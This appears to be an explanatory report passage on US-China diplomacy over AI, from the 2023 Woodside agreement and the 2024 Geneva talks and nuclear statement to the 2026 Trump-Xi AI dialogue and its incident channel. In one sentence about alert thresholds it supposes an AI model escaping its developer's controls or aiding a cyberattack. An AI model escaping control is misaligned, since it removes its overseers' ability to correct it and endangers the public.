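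The panel's two Chinese members are Song Haitao, president of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, and Wang Jian, a cloud computing specialist, according to newpages.asia's *UN appoints AI scientific panel members, 2 Chinese scientists selected*. Neither Zeng nor Zhang Linghan is on the panel. No nationality may have more than two members, and the United States also has two.

Members again serve in a personal capacity but must now disclose financial, professional and personal interests, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. The advisory body's terms of reference contained no such rule. Arguments about independence have continued despite the change. Ukraine abstained in the vote and objected to the Russian expert, citing the expert's close links to state institutions and senior position at a state-owned bank.

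China Daily (2026) reported that the panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the dialogue's first full session was scheduled to begin in Geneva. The next session is planned for New York in 2027, so the dialogue will meet less often than the advisory body wanted. The panel covers only non-military AI, which excludes weapons and nuclear command, two of the subjects for which Zeng had wanted a working group.

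Zhang Linghan's UN biography still lists her as a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law. Zeng has taken on more roles in AI safety. According to Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng*, he is the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and directs a Beijing laboratory on safe AI and "superalignment", which means keeping superintelligent systems in line with human values. He is also a non-resident senior fellow at the UN's disarmament research institute.

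Zeng co-chairs the AI committee of the World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation, and leads its safety programme with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. China Daily (2025) reported that the programme published a proposed global framework for AI safety in November 2025. Contributors included Alibaba's cloud business and the industry ministry's think tank, according to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*. A month earlier, in CGTN's *Expert* (2025), Zeng had stressed the UN's importance but said that no single platform could be expected to solve every problem. The state broadcaster still introduced him as a member of the advisory body, which had finished its work a year earlier.

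## The Biden-Xi agreement to hold government talks on AI

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping could commit their governments, unlike the experts at the UN. At Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, they agreed that the two countries would hold official talks on AI. Only one round took place while Biden was president, in Geneva in May 2024, and it ended without an agreement. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi set up a new dialogue in September 2026.

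### The approach to the summit

Relations were poor in early 2023. In February an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing. He went in June, and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen followed from 6 to 9 July.

Yellen went to talk about the economy, where AI was mainly a source of friction. The US government was preparing to limit American investment in Chinese chips, quantum computing and AI, and she told Chinese officials that any limits would be narrow. Biden ordered the limits in August. But her visit helped restore regular contact between the governments. She said that the world was big enough for both countries to thrive, and Xi used almost the same words at Woodside.

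Contacts on security resumed in the autumn. China attended Britain's AI summit at Bletchley Park in early November, and on 6 November American and Chinese officials held their first arms control talks in nearly five years. On 11 November the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported, citing unnamed sources, that Biden and Xi would pledge to ban AI from autonomous weapons, such as drones, and from the control of nuclear warheads.

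Biden and Xi announced no such pledge. The sources may have been wrong, or the two sides may have failed to agree in time. A pledge on drones was unlikely because in August the Pentagon had announced a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, citing China as the reason.

### Two accounts of one agreement

The governments published separate accounts of the summit. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) states a purpose for the talks, while Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) reports only that the leaders agreed to establish them. The full Chinese readout presents the talks as part of wider cooperation on AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #5*.

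| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| What the leaders did | Affirmed a need to address "the risks of advanced AI systems" and improve AI safety through government talks | Agreed to establish government talks on AI |
| Stated purpose | Risk and safety | None beyond cooperation on AI |
| Place among the results | Third, after drug control and military communication | First |

China's own text did not limit the talks to safety, so its diplomats could later raise anything to do with AI, including American restrictions on chips. The White House text suggests a focus on frontier AI, as Concordia AI noticed, but does not explicitly say that the leaders agreed to create a new channel.

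Concordia AI suggested that the order of items in the two lists might show how much each government cared about AI. This is plausible for the United States. Yukon Huang, in Huang, Kardon and Sheehan (2023), *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting*, judged that the White House's greatest successes were China's commitment on fentanyl ingredients and the return of military contacts, both of which the White House listed above AI.

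The order of the results is weaker evidence about China. In the same Chinese readout, Xi also listed areas for cooperation, with AI near the end, after drug control and law enforcement. Beijing may have put the AI talks first among the results because they were new and required no concession, whereas it was restoring military contacts that it had cut off.

Neither government announced a date, an agenda or a list of participants. Biden told reporters only that experts from the two countries would meet to discuss risk and safety. The White House readout ended with a list of subjects for continued consultation between officials. The list included arms control, agriculture and disability issues, but not AI.

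### Who would negotiate, and about what?

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, called the agreement "a modest deliverable" and gave the American side two pieces of advice.

Sheehan's first suggestion was that the United States find out which Chinese body it would be dealing with. The Cyberspace Administration had written most of China's domestic AI rules and was the lead author of the Global AI Governance Initiative, but the Ministry of Science and Technology had led the delegation to Bletchley. Sheehan thought that China's top leaders had sent mixed messages about which of the two would lead its AI diplomacy. The choice would affect the substance of the talks, because the two bodies have different expertise and concerns. A regulator of online content, for example, could be expected to approach "AI safety" differently from a ministry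 that funds research.

Sheehan also advised Washington to exchange practices with Beijing before seeking binding agreements. He argued that domestic regulations would probably matter more than any treaty, because each country would use them to put its understanding of AI risks into practice. In his view, international texts like the Bletchley Declaration had symbolic value and could mobilise money for research, but the "hard constraints" on developers were Biden's executive order on AI and the regulations and technical standards coming out of China. He thought officials could usefully begin by learning how the other side's rules worked.

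Trump revoked the executive order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which exposed a weakness in the argument. Domestic rules constrain companies only while a government keeps them, and an international agreement might have made the order harder to revoke. Sheehan's advice was still realistic for 2023, when neither government had settled on its own approach or was likely to accept limits written with a rival.

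Some American critics opposed any dealings with Beijing on AI because they thought it would not keep its word. The record of the military talks gave them some support. Isaac Kardon, Sheehan's colleague, described China's long pattern of cutting off defence contacts to show displeasure and then offering to restore them as a concession. China had last cut them off in August 2022.

One reply is that exchanging practices requires little trust. If Chinese officials explain how they test a model before release, the Americans can compare the explanation with published Chinese standards, and they lose little if it is incomplete. Promises about weapons require more trust, because neither country can inspect the software in the other's drones or command systems. The critics' objection was therefore much stronger against the pledge the *South China Morning Post* had reported than against the talks Biden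 and Xi announced.

### The Geneva meeting of May 2024

The talks took six months to arrange. In January 2024 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, met in Bangkok and aimed to hold the first round in the spring. Blinken confirmed the plan in Beijing in April, and the delegations met in Geneva on 14 May.

Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. American officials had also expected the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, to play a leading role. Few would have predicted this answer to Sheehan's question, since neither of the bodies he had discussed was in charge. Yang managed relations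 with the United States, and Beijing's choice of him suggests that it saw the meeting as at least as much about diplomacy between the two powers as about technology.

Before the meeting, American officials said they did not expect a joint statement and would not negotiate over their technology restrictions. At the meeting, each side described its approach to the risks of AI. The Americans argued that AI systems should be safe, secure and trustworthy. The Chinese explained how they were using AI for economic and social development and how they governed it, and said the UN should be the main channel for international governance.

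The two sides disagreed most sharply over each other's conduct. According to their statement, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, "including by" China. The Chinese protested against American restrictions and pressure on China's AI industry. Zhang Jun and Jeffrey DeLaurentis had had much the same exchange in the Security Council ten months earlier, but without naming each other's countries.

The US called the discussion candid, China called it in-depth and professional, and both wanted to keep talking. But they announced no working group and no date for another meeting. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander 2026), published by the Brookings Institution two years later, described the Geneva meeting as stalled and concluded that each delegation should combine senior officials with genuine technical experts.

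That would help with a subject such as how to test a model for dangerous abilities, but not with the dispute over restrictions, where the two sides understood each other and disagreed about policy. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted to set that dispute aside by excluding export controls, open-source policy and access to American models from the talks, and discussing only shared technical risks such as cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems. China would be giving up more than the United States, because it most wanted to discuss the restrictions.

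Sullivan went to Beijing in late August 2024 for three days of meetings. Afterwards China listed a second round of the AI talks among the steps the two sides would take, while the White House mentioned AI safety and risk more generally among the subjects for further work. The second round did not take place before Biden left office in January 2025. China had also suspended arms control talks in July 2024 in protest at American weapons sales to Taiwan, which gave the sceptics another example of the pattern Kardon described.

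### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

In the best-known result of this period, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met for the last time as presidents, in Lima on 16 November 2024. China's account of the meeting included the same commitment, whereas the two countries' accounts of the Woodside meeting had differed. An American official told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before.

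The leaders' statement on human control covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the early-warning and intelligence systems that would inform that decision. A president with only minutes to act on an AI system's false alarm would still satisfy it, because a human would be making the decision. On other military uses, Biden and Xi said only that the two countries should weigh the risks and develop AI prudently and responsibly. They set no way of checking compliance.

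The commitment also required little of either country. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar one in 2022, and China had shown no sign of wanting to let a machine make the decision. Still, it was a change in China's public position. At the Security Council in July 2023, Zeng Yi had argued for the principle but China's ambassador had not. Sixteen months later, Xi endorsed it alongside Biden.

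It is unclear how much the Geneva talks contributed. The White House attributed the leaders' broader agreement to address AI risks to "candid and constructive dialogue" on AI and to the two countries' support for each other's UN resolutions. It did not link the nuclear sentence to Geneva, and neither government had mentioned nuclear weapons in its public account of that meeting. The press had reported a pledge on nuclear command before the talks existed, so the idea probably came from elsewhere, most likely from officials who worked on arms control. Biden and Xi had by then delivered roughly half of what the *South China Morning Post* had predicted a year earlier, but had still agreed nothing specific about autonomous weapons.

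### A new dialogue under Trump

The channel lapsed when Trump returned to office. After he visited Beijing in May 2026, China announced an AI dialogue as a result of the summit but gave no time frame. The United States had issued no similar statement when the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. By July the two governments were planning talks for September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), which called them the first on AI under Trump.

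Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September and focused on trade and AI, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry said the latest round of trade consultations had included a "first dialogue" on AI under the consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

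The Treasury and China's trade negotiators therefore ran the new channel, instead of the diplomats and security officials who had met in Geneva. Bessent and He had more authority than Chhabra or Yang and met more often, so the talks were less likely to lapse because no date had been set. However, the arrangement grouped AI safety with tariffs and chip sales, which MacCarthy and Schonander had wanted to keep separate from it, and either side could delay progress on one issue to gain concessions on another.

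Trump and Xi formally established the dialogue during Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", a name quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

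In other respects the two texts are much closer to each other than the 2023 texts were. In both, the purpose of the dialogue is to exchange views on risks and benefits, and both provide for a communication channel for incidents. The matching sentences suggest that officials negotiated them together. They differ slightly on the timing of the next exchange, which China expected "in" November and the White House "by" November.

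The main disagreement was over the name. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes intelligence sound fake, and the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead. China's text does not mention this agreement and uses "AI" throughout. The White House probably overstated what Xi had accepted. The term is also confusing because the administration uses it for AI in general, not only for what researchers call superintelligence.

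The order of items in China's list also proves little about their importance. In September 2026, AI came seventh of eight, just ahead of the loan of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. The reasoning that Concordia AI tentatively applied to Woodside would imply that AI had become much less important to Beijing, even though China was now agreeing to more.

The incident channel was the main addition to what Biden and Xi had agreed. Some people compared it with the Cold War "red telephone", but *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Setting the threshold is difficult because a company whose model has escaped its controls or helped in a cyberattack may not want its own government to know, let alone a rival's, and a warning could reveal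 what the model can do. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

### The November 2026 exchange

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides, in the next stage, to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was close to what Sheehan had recommended three years earlier. Bessent said Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

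A week later, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the two sides again gave different accounts. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the countries to strengthen communication and coordination against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI always remains under human control. It presents this as Xi's own position, does not say that Trump agreed to it, and contains nothing about military decisions.

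The next day Bessent claimed much more, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he was right, the agreement went well beyond the 2024 nuclear statement and revived the non-nuclear half of the pledge that the press had expected at Woodside.

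Bessent's wording was loose. He referred at one point to "any military decisions" and at others to major military actions or operations. The first would cover a single drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the order to begin an attack. Requiring a human to be "involved" is also weaker than requiring human control, since involvement could mean approving a list of targets that a machine had drawn up. Without a published text or confirmation from Beijing, his remarks are evidence of what the American side thought it had heard, but not yet of a commitment by China.

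It is also unclear whether the exchange promised for November was a separate session. The South Korean news agency Yonhap suggested in September that it meant the Shenzhen summit itself, and Bessent described the summit as a chance to advance the dialogue, which fits that reading. Neither Xinhua's report nor Bessent's account of the results mentions a meeting of officials on AI, an exchange of testing methods or a working incident channel.

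Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump and Xi had left their differences over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Three days before they met, the US Commerce Department had moved to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Bessent said that competition would not affect the agreement on military AI, and in the same interview called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The two leaders planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
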